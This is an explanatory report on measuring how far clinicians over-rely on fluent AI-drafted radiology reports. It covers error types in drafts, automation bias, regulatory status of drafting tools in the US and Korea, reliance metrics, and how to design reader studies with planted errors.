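# Measuring over-reliance on fluent machine-generated clinical reports

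## AI-drafted reports and how clinicians come to accept their errors

An AI-drafted clinical report is a report on a patient's examination that an AI system writes and a clinician then checks, edits and signs. The practice is most developed in radiology. For example, a radiologist opens a chest X-ray with a complete draft report beside it, compares the draft with the image, makes any needed changes and signs. The signed report goes into the patient's record, and other doctors act on it.

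A good draft saves dictation and can draw attention to something the radiologist would have missed. But an error in a draft may remain in the signed report even though the same radiologist, working alone, would have got that point right. Researchers call this over-reliance. Counting the errors in signed reports is not enough to measure it, because radiologists also make mistakes without drafts, and some of those mistakes are the same as the ones in the drafts.

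Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. The largest group, 36 studies, covered chest X-rays, and the rest covered CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, pathology and a few smaller fields. They judged no study to be at low risk of bias and rated 86 at high or serious risk.

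### What a radiology report contains

The body of a radiology report has two parts. The findings describe what the images show and note important problems that are absent, such as a pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around a lung). The impression is a short conclusion that gives the likely diagnosis, how urgent it is, and sometimes what to do next. A referring doctor in a hurry may read only the impression.

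According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), the American Institute of Ultrasound in Medicine requires a signed ultrasound report to include the reason for the examination, findings in standard terms, an impression, a comparison with earlier studies, and a note of any significant discrepancy between the preliminary and final versions. In the United States, the interpreting physician signs the report, while in the United Kingdom, suitably trained sonographers can issue ultrasound reports themselves. Elnaeem found no framework that shifts any accountability for the report to software, so whoever signs it is responsible for every sentence in the draft.

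### How a model turns an image into text

Many current drafting tools use a vision-language model, which takes images as input and produces text. An image encoder first divides the X-ray into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers. A connecting layer puts those numbers into a form that a language model can process. The language model then builds the report one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, given the image and the text so far, and selects one. The probability of a whole report of *n* words is therefore a product:

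P(report | image) = P(w₁ | image) × P(w₂ | w₁, image) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁, image)

Developers train the model on a large collection of images, adjusting it until this probability is high for the reports that radiologists wrote about them. 백 (2026) reported in *숨빗AI, 시리즈A·스케일업 팁스로 150억원 확보* that the Korean company Soombit.ai trained its chest X-ray tool, AIRead-CXR, on about 14 million images and reports, and that the tool returns a draft in one or two seconds.

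Some other tools write an impression from findings the radiologist has already dictated. Presto, which HOPPR began selling in June 2026, collects the outputs of whichever image-analysis models a practice has chosen and places them in the radiologist's own template, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). A tool's input affects which errors it can make. One that works from dictated findings never receives the scan, so it cannot miss a lesion there, but it can leave a dictated lesion out of the impression.

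The formula also shows why a fluent draft may be wrong. Every factor after the first depends on the preceding words as well as the image, and radiology reports are so repetitive that the preceding words alone can make a plausible continuation likely. "Small left pleural effusion with no pneumothorax" and "Small right pleural effusion with no pneumothorax" are equally fluent and share six of their seven words, but they place fluid on opposite sides of the chest, which matters if a doctor is about to drain it with a needle. Automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE can miss the same kind of error because they measure how much a generated text overlaps with a reference text. Huang and colleagues note that these scores do not show whether a report missed a critical lesion.

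*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, a 2025 study, compares the AI draft to a trainee's report, which a senior radiologist verifies and edits. The comparison fits the workflow, but a senior radiologist usually knows the trainee, can ask what they saw, and may take clumsy or hesitant wording as a sign to check a passage again. A language model's wording is much the same whether or not the image supports it, so the radiologist mostly loses that warning.

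### Kinds of error in a draft

Errors in AI-drafted reports fall into a few types. The examples below are invented, but a radiologist could see similar errors in the draft report for an ordinary chest X-ray.

| Kind of error | Line in the draft | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | "Small right pneumothorax." | No air outside the lung |
| Omitted finding | "The lungs are clear." | A nodule in the left upper lobe |
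| Wrong side or site | "Fracture of the left sixth rib." | The fracture is on the right |
| Wrong severity | "Small pleural effusion." | Fluid fills half of one side of the chest |
| Wrong comparison | "Unchanged since the previous scan." | The shadow has doubled in size, or there is no previous scan |
| Misplaced certainty | "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe." | A faint shadow with several possible causes |

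Several of these errors appear in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, which tested five models on X-rays from an emergency department. A 35-year-old man with chest discomfort had fluid around the left lung and an enlarged heart outline. The model MedVersa described both correctly but added a pneumothorax that was not there. Another model, Lingshu, generated statements comparing the X-ray with an earlier one. Phrases like "no interval change" are common in the reports models learn from, and a model can reproduce them even when its input includes no earlier image. For a 79-year-old man with breathlessness, two of the models left out signs of congestion in the lungs.

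In the same study, the median report length was five words for radiologists, ten for AIRead and 275 for MedGemma, a general medical model whose longer reports give someone more statements to check.

Human reports contain errors too, which makes raw error rates in drafts hard to interpret. In one large chest X-ray comparison that Huang and colleagues describe, experts accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The rate of missed findings was 18.5% for AI reports and 17.8% for radiologists' reports. The AI reports were nearly as good by these measures, but the figures don't show what happens when a radiologist starts from an AI draft and edits it.

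### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, including their own observations. Psychologists described it in the 1990s in studies of pilots using cockpit aids. It can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on incorrect output, as when a radiologist leaves an invented pneumothorax in the report. In an omission error, a person misses something because it is missing from the output, as when a radiologist signs "The lungs are clear" without noticing a nodule.

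Huang and colleagues use "commission" and "omission" for faults in the draft itself, meaning unsupported findings that the model has added and relevant ones it has left out. To avoid confusion, this report calls these invented and omitted findings, and keeps "commission" and "omission" for errors made by the reader (the clinician who interprets the case). An invented finding leads to no commission error if the reader deletes it. One faulty line can lead the reader to make both errors. A radiologist who signs "fracture of the left sixth rib" when the break is on the right has accepted a false statement and missed a fracture.

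A draft can lead a reader into these errors in at least three ways. One is anchoring, in which a first estimate pulls later judgement toward it. A radiologist who reads "mild heart failure" before looking at the image starts from that diagnosis, and ambiguous shadows then look like fluid. Errors of severity and certainty seem especially prone to anchoring, because the image has no sharp cutoff that would contradict the text.

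A draft can also narrow the search. The reader checks each place it mentions, finds the description accurate and stops. Radiologists knew of a similar problem long before AI, in which a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss a second. With drafts, the danger is that the reader misses what the draft omits. A fully normal draft is the extreme case because it gives the reader no particular place to look. Some of the commercial appeal of drafting tools depends on such drafts. At the launch of M4CXR, a chest X-ray tool from the Korean company Deepnoid, the head of an imaging centre said that about 95 of every 100 health-check X-rays are normal, and that if the tool filtered those out, the radiologist would have only five to look at, as 조 (2026) reported in *촤우식 딥노이드 "의료 AI 선도기업 될 것"*. A lesion that the tool had missed among the 95 would then get little or no human attention.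 The centre head, a radiologist, also listed excessive dependence on AI among the problems still to solve, along with hallucinated content and unclear legal liability.

Checking a sentence also takes effort that accepting it does not, because the clinician may have to open an earlier scan, find the matching image and measure. Errors of comparison take the most effort to catch. Huang and colleagues note that automation bias makes people verify computer advice less, especially when verification is complex.

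AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a reader study in which five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays. With AIRead drafts, they took 14 seconds less per image on average, and their sensitivity for certain findings rose. The gain in sensitivity is evidence that drafts can help. But the time saved is ambiguous, because the radiologists could have spent less time dictating or less time examining the images, and total time alone can't distinguish the two.

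*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors using diagnostic AI, including an automation-bias experiment in mammography and an eye-tracking study. Readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong or when the AI had missed a cancer. This is good reason to expect drafts to cause both commission and omission errors. However, the evidence comes from image aids, most of which supply a mark, a score or a category rather than sentences that the reader will sign as their own.

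Sánchez reports a trial in which wrong diagnostic advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. The explanations for this effect are less certain. Sánchez proposes that the AI's output anchors the clinician's judgement and that the clinician settles disagreements by deferring to it, but presents this as a hypothesis whose links nobody has estimated. The claim about effort comes from earlier decision-support systems. The closest support for narrowed search comes from the image studies, and recording where readers look while they work from a draft would test it more directly. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm rests on single or weakly designed studies, which cannot establish how large the effect is or how long it lasts.

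### Where drafting tools stood in late 2026

The best-known regulatory step in the United States came in June 2026, when Aidoc (2026), a company that sells imaging AI to hospitals, announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted breakthrough device designation to First Read. First Read analyses chest X-rays and drafts report text. The FDA gives this designation to devices that could substantially improve the diagnosis or treatment of serious disease, and it gives the company closer contact with the agency and priority in review. It does not permit the company to market the device or mean that the FDA has found the device safe or effective. Aidoc states that First Read is for investigational use only.

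The designation also covers only four life-threatening findings, whereas Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, describes a tool meant to draft reports for more than 100. In its announcement, Aidoc itself names automation bias as a known risk of generative AI in reporting.

A second company followed in late November. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), its drafting software, also investigational, uses the patient's history and earlier images and reports as well as the current scan. The company adds that only 16% of devices with breakthrough status have received marketing authorisation, though the rest presumably include many still in development. In its internal validation, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. Including these findings in a draft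 could help patients, but only if the radiologist keeps them.

The FDA has meanwhile cleared related tools. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which detects and locates suspected abnormalities, received clearance in September 2026. That clearance is for a detection aid and does not amount to approval of machine-written reports.

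South Korea has gone further. In January 2025, its regulator issued a guideline for approving generative AI medical devices, the first in the world according to the law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025). AIRead-CXR was approved on 1 April 2026 as a class 3 device, the second-highest of four risk classes, and M4CXR was approved in June. By September, Deepnoid had a contract to supply M4CXR to the 1,050-bed Jeonbuk National University Hospital, according to Kim's *DEEPNOID Inc. Supplies AI X-Ray Report Generation Solution* (2026).

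A drafting tool can pass a demanding test that does not measure over-reliance, as M4CXR did in the trial behind its approval. *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* (Kim, 2026) reports that Deepnoid used existing cases from several hospitals to compare the rate of wrong diagnoses in M4CXR's drafts with the rate in radiologists' reports, and found the drafts no worse within the trial's margin. Suppose that a radiologist and a tool each get 5 cases in 100 wrong, and that these are different cases. A radiologist who caught all of the tool's errors and accepted all of its correct diagnoses would sign 100 correct reports. One who accepted every draft would sign five wrong reports, all for patients the radiologist would have diagnosed correctly alone. Comparing the tool's drafts with radiologists' reports would give the same result in both situations.

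Korean specialists have been more cautious than the approvals might suggest. For the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 thoracic radiologists tried AIRead-CXR and another drafting tool, KARA-CXR, on 60 X-rays from their own hospitals. The cases came from six settings, including emergency rooms and intensive care. According to a summary by the blogger jryoungw, in *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, the panel reached positive consensus on only two questions, both about health screening. It agreed that the tools were reliable for screening, and that they were appropriate for screening in hospitals with radiologists, provided a radiologist validates each report.

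## What to count as over-reliance

The Korean panel's condition that a radiologist validate each report protects patients only if the radiologist catches the errors. Over-reliance is one reason a radiologist might miss them, but it is hard to measure because researchers can't observe what a reader working from a draft would have written without it. They have to estimate what the reader would have written, using separate readings without a draft or an answer the reader gives before seeing the AI output.

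### Errors that stay in the signed report

The simplest measure is the error acceptance rate:

error acceptance rate = draft errors still present in the signed reports ÷ all errors in the drafts that readers received

The denominator of the over-reliance rate counts an error once for every reader who sees it, so one wrong line in a draft given to ten readers counts ten times. It excludes correct drafts, because a rate per report would fall whenever researchers added more of them, even if readers caught no more errors. Researchers also need rules for counting partial corrections in the numerator, since a reader may soften "pneumothorax" to "possible pneumothorax" instead of deleting it.

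Excess error acceptance subtracts the errors that readers would also make without help:

excess error acceptance = error acceptance rate − rate of the same errors in comparable readings without the draft

The denominator of the second rate is likewise every chance a reader had to make the same error. An unaided reader's error counts as the same only if it matches the specific error in the draft. If the draft leaves out a nodule, the unaided reader must miss that nodule. If the draft invents a pneumothorax, the unaided reader must report one unprompted, which will be rare.

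Subtracting the unaided error rate from the error acceptance rate can change which errors look worst. If 50% of readers sign a draft that omits a faint nodule, but 40% miss the nodule when they work alone, the excess is 10 percentage points. If 15% sign a draft with an invented pneumothorax, and nobody reports one when working alone, the excess is 15 points. The omission has more than three times the error acceptance rate of the invented finding, but the invented finding leads to more additional errors.

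An invented study shows the arithmetic. Ten readers each work through a set of drafts, 40 of which contain one planted error each, for a total of 400 planted errors. In the signed reports 140 remain, an error acceptance rate of 35%. In matched readings of the same cases without a draft, the same errors appear 40 times in 400, or 10%. The excess is 25 percentage points, or 100 errors.

That 100 is the number of errors the draft caused minus the number it prevented. A wrong sentence in the draft might prevent an error by sending a reader who would have erred alone back to the image. The draft caused 100 errors if it prevented none, and all 140 of the errors in the signed reports if it prevented all 40 that readers would have made alone. The number of over-reliant decisions is therefore between 100 and 140, provided that the matched readings are a fair guide to what the readers would have done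 without the draft.

### An answer recorded before the AI output

To identify individual over-reliant decisions, a researcher has to know what the reader thought before seeing the AI output. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) uses a procedure from psychological research on advice, in which a person makes a decision, receives advice and then decides again. The first answer, the AI output and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences.

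An older way of counting ignores the first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's reliance on AI advice and found that ten used the older count and ten the one from Schemmer and colleagues. The two disagree about half of the sequences:

| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Older count | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
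| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted |
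| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

The older count of over-reliance includes cases where the reader and the AI make the same mistake and the reader doesn't correct it. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because the AI has only confirmed what the reader already believed. They argue, partly on ethical grounds, that an AI system that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis is different from one that fails to correct a wrong diagnosis. A published "over-reliance rate" may follow either convention, so the convention needs checking before rates are compared.

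The sequence right, wrong, wrong is a harmful reversal. Its rate is:

harmful reversal rate = decisions where the reader was first right, the AI wrong and the final answer wrong ÷ all decisions where the reader was first right and the AI wrong

Relative self-reliance (RSR) has the same denominator and counts the decisions that ended well:

RSR = decisions where the reader was first right, the AI wrong and the final answer right ÷ all decisions where the reader was first right and the AI wrong

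The harmful reversal rate is therefore 1 − RSR. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the opposite situation, in which the AI could have helped:

RAIR = decisions where the reader was first wrong, the AI right and the final answer right ÷ all decisions where the reader was first wrong and the AI right

Neither ratio means much without the other. A reader who never changes an answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of 0%, while a reader who adopts every AI answer has the reverse. An RSR of 50% may come from two harmful reversals in four opportunities or from 200 in 400, so a study should also report the number of harmful reversals per 100 cases, which is closer to the number of patients affected.

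According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*, three of the five radiologists in the AIRead reader study noted a nodule when they first read one X-ray. The AI draft described scattered calcified granulomas, which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. Four of the five then put the calcifications in their reports, and only one kept the nodule. Without the first readings, a researcher would see that four radiologists agreed with the draft, but not that any had changed their minds. Judging whether the changes were harmful requires a reference standard, because the draft was right if the shadow was an old scar but wrong if it was an early cancer.

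In ordinary use, the reader sees the draft from the start and never records an independent answer. Without that answer, an evaluator cannot distinguish a harmful reversal from a mistake the reader would have made anyway, or count the cases that form the denominators of RAIR and RSR. Raees and Papangelis likewise note that experiments that show advice from the beginning support fewer measures. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 asked for a decision before showing advice.

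Researchers could also ask radiologists for a first answer before showing them the AI's draft, but this changes the task. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, meaning techniques that make people think before they take advice, among the interventions that improved reliance, and committing to a first answer may work similarly. The default also differs, because a reader who does nothing at the second step of a two-step experiment keeps their own answer, while a radiologist who changes nothing in a draft signs the AI's answer. Harmful reversal rates from two-step studies could therefore understate over-reliance on drafts, though only a direct comparison would settle this.

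Excess error acceptance is the practical substitute, since it requires only a comparable set of readings without drafts. It can also bound RSR. In the invented study, the readers would have avoided the planted error in about 360 of the 400 readings without the draft, and the draft caused between 100 and 140 errors. If the matched readings were used in place of first answers, RSR would lie between 61% and 72%. However, excess error acceptance cannot identify the particular decisions in which the draft led a reader into error.

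### Why average accuracy can rise

Most studies of reliance also report how often the final decisions were right, as did 16 of the 22 reviewed by Raees and Papangelis. This average combines how readers handle correct and incorrect output. If most of the output is correct, those cases dominate the average, which can improve while readers accept a large share of the errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found that physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% even though 23 correct answers became wrong.

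Average quality scores for reports have the same weakness. In the prospective study *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who worked from AI drafts wrote reports with a mean quality score of 4.36, against 4.12 for those who worked without them. This is good evidence that the drafts helped on the whole, but it doesn't show whether some of the aided reports contained new errors taken from the drafts. Because two junior radiologists reported on each patient, one with the draft and one without, researchers could check whether each error in a draft appeared in the aided report and in the unaided one.

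The invented study can show how benefit and harm add up. Suppose that when the draft is correct, it cuts the readers' own errors from 15% of reports to 6%, a benefit of 9 percentage points. When the draft contains an error, the harm is the excess of 25 points. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are wrong. The net benefit per 100 reports is then:

net benefit = 9 × (1 − *p*) − 25 × *p*

If one draft in ten is wrong, the readers sign 8.9 errors per 100 reports with drafts and 14.5 without, so the tool clearly reduces errors on average. But the readers would have avoided 2.5 of those 8.9 errors if they had worked alone, and the patients affected would have been better off without the tool.

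Harm equals benefit when 25 × *p* = 9 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 9/(25 + 9), or about 26%. Above that share, the drafts do more harm than good. This treats all errors as equally serious, which they may not be. The errors in the drafts might put a fracture on the wrong side, while the errors that correct drafts prevent might mostly be small omissions. If each planted error does *w* times as much harm as one of the readers' own errors, the break-even point becomes:

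break-even share = 9 ÷ (25 × *w* + 9)

With *w* = 3 this is 9/84, or about 11%. The table gives the net benefit per 100 reports in both cases, with one of the readers' own errors as the unit:

| Share of drafts that are wrong | Errors equally harmful | Planted errors three times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 2.2 | −7.8 |
| 30% | −1.2 | −16.2 |

Readers behave the same way in the last column, but a different judgement about severity changes a tool with errors in 20% of its drafts from mildly helpful to clearly harmful. A study should therefore state the severity weight it uses and show the results for several others.

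The share of wrong drafts must be the share the tool produces in ordinary use. Experiments usually include a far higher share so that there are enough errors to study. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, for example, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of the advice each person saw was wrong. Average accuracy with such a mixture is a poor guide to accuracy in normal use. RAIR and RSR are less sensitive to the mixture because each is calculated from only correct or only wrong advice. The mixture can still affect them, because readers who encounter an error in every second draft will probably check more carefully than readers who encounter one a week. The 25 points in the invented study might therefore be larger in a quiet clinic with a good tool.

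### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong places

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to calling every accepted AI error over-reliance. They cite experiments in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the advice too little. But in a count of individual decisions, most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is over-reliance by the usual definition.

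Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. A person over-relies if this level is higher than that of an ideal decision-maker with the same information. The rest of the performance loss, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following the AI on the wrong cases.

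For example, suppose that a reader and a set of drafts disagree on 100 yes-or-no findings, and that the drafts are right on 70. An ideal reader who could always tell which was right would side with the drafts on those 70 and get all 100 right. Another reader also sides with the drafts 70 times, but in effect at random. This reader accepts 49 correct lines and 21 wrong ones, overrules the other nine wrong lines, and gets 58 right. Both readers have a reliance level of 70%. Telling the second reader to trust the drafts less would lead to more errors, since siding with them at random on only 50 findings would give 50 right answers.

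The 21 accepted errors are still harmful reversals affecting 21 patients, whatever their cause, so a safety study should count them. But a hospital cannot tell from the number alone whether to discourage use of the drafts or to make errors easier to spot. Guo and colleagues also measure each kind of loss by its consequences instead of treating all wrong decisions alike, and the break-even calculation includes a weight for the same reason.

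### Ratings of the AI's report

In many evaluations of drafting tools, experts judge whether the AI's report is good enough. In 66 of the 101 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, the system produced its report or other output on its own and was evaluated afterwards. Only 15 studies examined clinicians using AI text while drafting a report. Expert ratings can show that a tool is worth testing further, but they cannot measure over-reliance, because nobody edits and signs the draft.

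In September 2025, Eui Jin Hwang of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues published a rating study in *Radiology* of KARA-CXR, one of the two tools that the Korean panel tried. Seven thoracic radiologists independently judged AI reports and radiologists' reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. They found 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports acceptable with at most minor revision, a difference small enough to be chance. They found fewer of the AI reports acceptable without any revision, 66.8% compared with 75.7% of the radiologists' reports.

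The AI and radiologist reports scored almost the same on the first standard but made quite different errors. The AI reports identified 81.2% of X-rays with abnormalities that needed referral, while the radiologists' reports identified 59.4%. But the AI reports also flagged 19% of the X-rays that had no such abnormality, compared with 6.4% for the radiologists. A radiologist working from the AI drafts would have many chances both to pick up a missed abnormality and to accept a false one. The acceptability scores don't show how often each would happen, which is what RAIR and RSR describe.

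The same applies to the large chest X-ray comparison in the review by Huang and colleagues, in which experts accepted AI reports nearly as often as radiologists' reports. False-positive findings were slightly more common in the AI reports (11.3% against 9.7%). Each percentage is out of 8,580 repeated ratings by several readers, not 8,580 separate reports. Huang and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence on expert acceptance as very low.

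A tool can even do better than radiologists on this kind of test. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, three thoracic radiologists rated reports without knowing who or what had written them. They recorded serious disagreement in 5.3% of ratings for AIRead, 13.9% for the original reports by radiologists, and 16.8% to 43.0% for the other four models. A reader of AIRead's reports has fewer serious errors to catch, but these figures don't measure whether readers catch them. Readers may also have little reason to keep looking when serious errors are so rare.

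Raters can also be generous. *MRI2Rep* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on liver MRI scans. Two radiologists judged 40 AI reports and 60 original ones against the images, without knowing which were which. One accepted 75% of the AI reports and 95% of the originals, and the other accepted 70% and 100%. Yet on scans with lesions, the system's F1 score for matching the type and location of each lesion was only 29.4%. F1 penalizes both missed and invented lesions. A system that listed ten lesions on scans with ten real ones, and got three right, would score 30%.

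The two results do not directly conflict, because the radiologists rated a sample of all scans, including some with no lesion, and could pass a report with a minor fault. But the AI's reports may also have biased their ratings, which is the problem a reader study tries to detect. A rater who sees the AI's report next to the scan can be anchored by it, much like a radiologist who has to sign it, and may pass a report that omits a lesion because the rater missed it too. The two radiologists agreed almost perfectly, but this does not rule out anchoring, since the same text could have misled both.

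Acceptability ratings are still useful for roughly estimating the share of drafts that are wrong, which the break-even calculation needs. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, 11.6% of the AI reports failed the looser standard and 33.2% failed the stricter one. With the invented break-even point of 26%, the drafts would be worthwhile under the looser standard but not under the stricter one. However, a report that needs revision may only be badly worded, so a count of clinically important errors would be a better input.

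### What readers say about their own reliance

Another common approach is to ask readers whether they trusted the AI or felt that it influenced them. But Schemmer and colleagues define reliance as behaviour, which is separate from any feeling about the tool. A radiologist may be sceptical of AI in general and still sign an incorrect AI draft at the end of a long shift.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also tended to follow its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so self-reported reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even if self-reports predicted this behaviour perfectly, they would not measure over-reliance, because people also follow advice that is right.

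Asking radiologists about errors is even harder. They normally delete any line in the draft that they know is wrong, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they have not noticed. They cannot report being misled by an error they still believe.

*NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included such a question in a small test of a model that drafts CT reports and explains its reasoning. Two radiologists with at least ten years of practice read ten cases, first without the AI and then, after a short distraction, with its reasoning and a draft report they could edit. They rated the statement "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions" 4.95 out of 5 on average, which means 19 of the 20 ratings were 5 and one was 4. In every case, both radiologists said they would re-examine the scan if the AI disagreed with them.

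Other answers suggest that such ratings may not accurately reflect what happened. The radiologists agreed that the AI's suggestions had improved their final decisions (average 4.70), but they gave a much lower rating to the statement that it had found something they had missed (2.60), and said they had missed nothing in their first reading. The suggestions could have improved their wording or confidence, but it is hard to see how they could have improved the detection of disease.

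Myronenko and colleagues describe the results as preliminary perceptions and say that diagnostic accuracy and safety need separate evaluation. They also warn that radiologists always read each case unaided first, so memory of the case may have contributed to the apparent benefits, including a fall in average reading and reporting time from about 26 minutes to 13. That first reading could have served as the independent answer that RAIR and RSR require. But to measure over-reliance, the researchers would also have had to compare each radiologist's two reports with a reference standard and include enough drafts with known errors to test whether the radiologists caught them.

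## Choosing cases and planting errors in drafts

To count the errors that readers accept, researchers need drafts whose mistakes they already know. They sample cases, establish what each case shows, obtain drafts, insert errors or pick out existing ones, ask radiologists to check the result, and brief the readers. Choices at any of these steps can raise or lower the measured over-reliance.

### Sampling the cases

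*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes the uncontroversial requirements. The images should come from the patients who would have the test in practice. The readers should resemble the radiologists who would interpret the test, and should not know which patients have the disease or how common it is among the cases.

An ordinary sample of cases often contains too little disease to study. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has a detectable cancer, so researchers add cancer cases to the set. The higher proportion of cancers changes how radiologists read, even if nobody tells them.

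Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, took screening mammograms from 379 women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. Study radiologists, who did not know that half the women had cancer, read all 758 women's mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. The table compares their decisions with those other radiologists made on the same mammograms during routine screening. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that led to a recall, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the radiologists did not recall.

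| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched set, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched set, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold for raising an alarm, and that the AI, whose threshold came from ordinary screening, partly reversed this shift. With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers they had missed without it, but missed 39 they had found without it. The comparison with routine screening is less reliable, because different radiologists made the original decisions, and they could also see the women's biopsy history and reported symptoms.

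A shift like this would distort excess error acceptance, which subtracts the errors readers make without a draft from those they accept with one. Suppose drafts omit these cancers and readers accept half of the omissions. Unaided readers missed 19% of the cancers in the enriched set, which gives an excess of 31 percentage points. The original screeners missed 39%, which would give an excess of 11 points. Readers' acceptance of the drafts would probably also differ between the two settings, so neither figure can be substituted for the other. Researchers should use the same mix of cases with and without drafts, and state what it was.

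### Fixing the reference standard

The safest evidence about a case comes from outside the image that readers see. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a cancer registry based on pathology. In the study that Mallett and colleagues analysed, experienced radiologists used colonoscopy reports alongside the CT scans to decide which patients had polyps. But a full report has many findings, such as a slightly enlarged heart, that no biopsy or later test will settle. Researchers need a panel of experts to judge those.

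The panel should not see the drafts. If its members start from the same text as the readers, they may accept the same errors, which then count as correct. Suppose the drafts contain 100 errors and the panel overlooks 20 of them. Readers accept 15 of those 20, which are hard to spot, and 20 of the other 80. The true error acceptance rate is 35%, but the study reports 20 out of 80, or 25%. It also marks the readers wrong for correcting five errors that the panel overlooked. Old signed reports can have the same problem if the hospital was already using a drafting tool when its radiologists wrote them.

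Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, showed how much can depend on the reference standard. In their crossover study, 51 Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The images came from a public repository, and the AI was trained on other images with labels from the same source. The researchers chose the 50 images so that the AI's answers matched that source's labels for 70% of them.

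They then scored the same answers against grades from a new panel of one radiologist and two residents, who had graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. The panel graded 23 of the 50 knees as doubtful, between healthy and arthritic, and the main analysis excluded these knees.

| | Repository labels, 50 images | New panel, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
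| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Statistical test of the gain | p = 0.002 | p = 0.178 |
| Over-reliance, as a share of all answers given with AI | 15.6% | 7.8% |

Over-reliance here is the older count of every agreement with a wrong AI answer. As a share of the wrong AI answers the students saw, it was about 52% under the repository labels and 35% under the panel's. Roughly half of the fall in over-reliance from 15.6% to 7.8% came from dropping the doubtful knees, and the rest came from five knees that the repository labelled healthy and the panel labelled arthritic. The AI had classified three of these as arthritic, so 101 agreements with it no longer counted as over-reliance. It had classified the other two as healthy, so 51 agreements that had counted as correct under the repository labels became over-reliance.

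Those 51 answers show how a reference standard can hide over-reliance, although in this study the total went down when the standard changed. Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the repository shared a bias, so the study is not direct evidence about references made with AI help. It also does not establish that the new panel was right, since the panel's members agreed only slightly on the five-grade scale (kappa 0.181, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The gain in accuracy shrank mainly because the doubtful knees were left out, since there was no significant gain on the remaining 27 with the repository labels either. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what to do with cases the panel cannot settle, and avoid planting errors in them.

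### Real errors or planted ones

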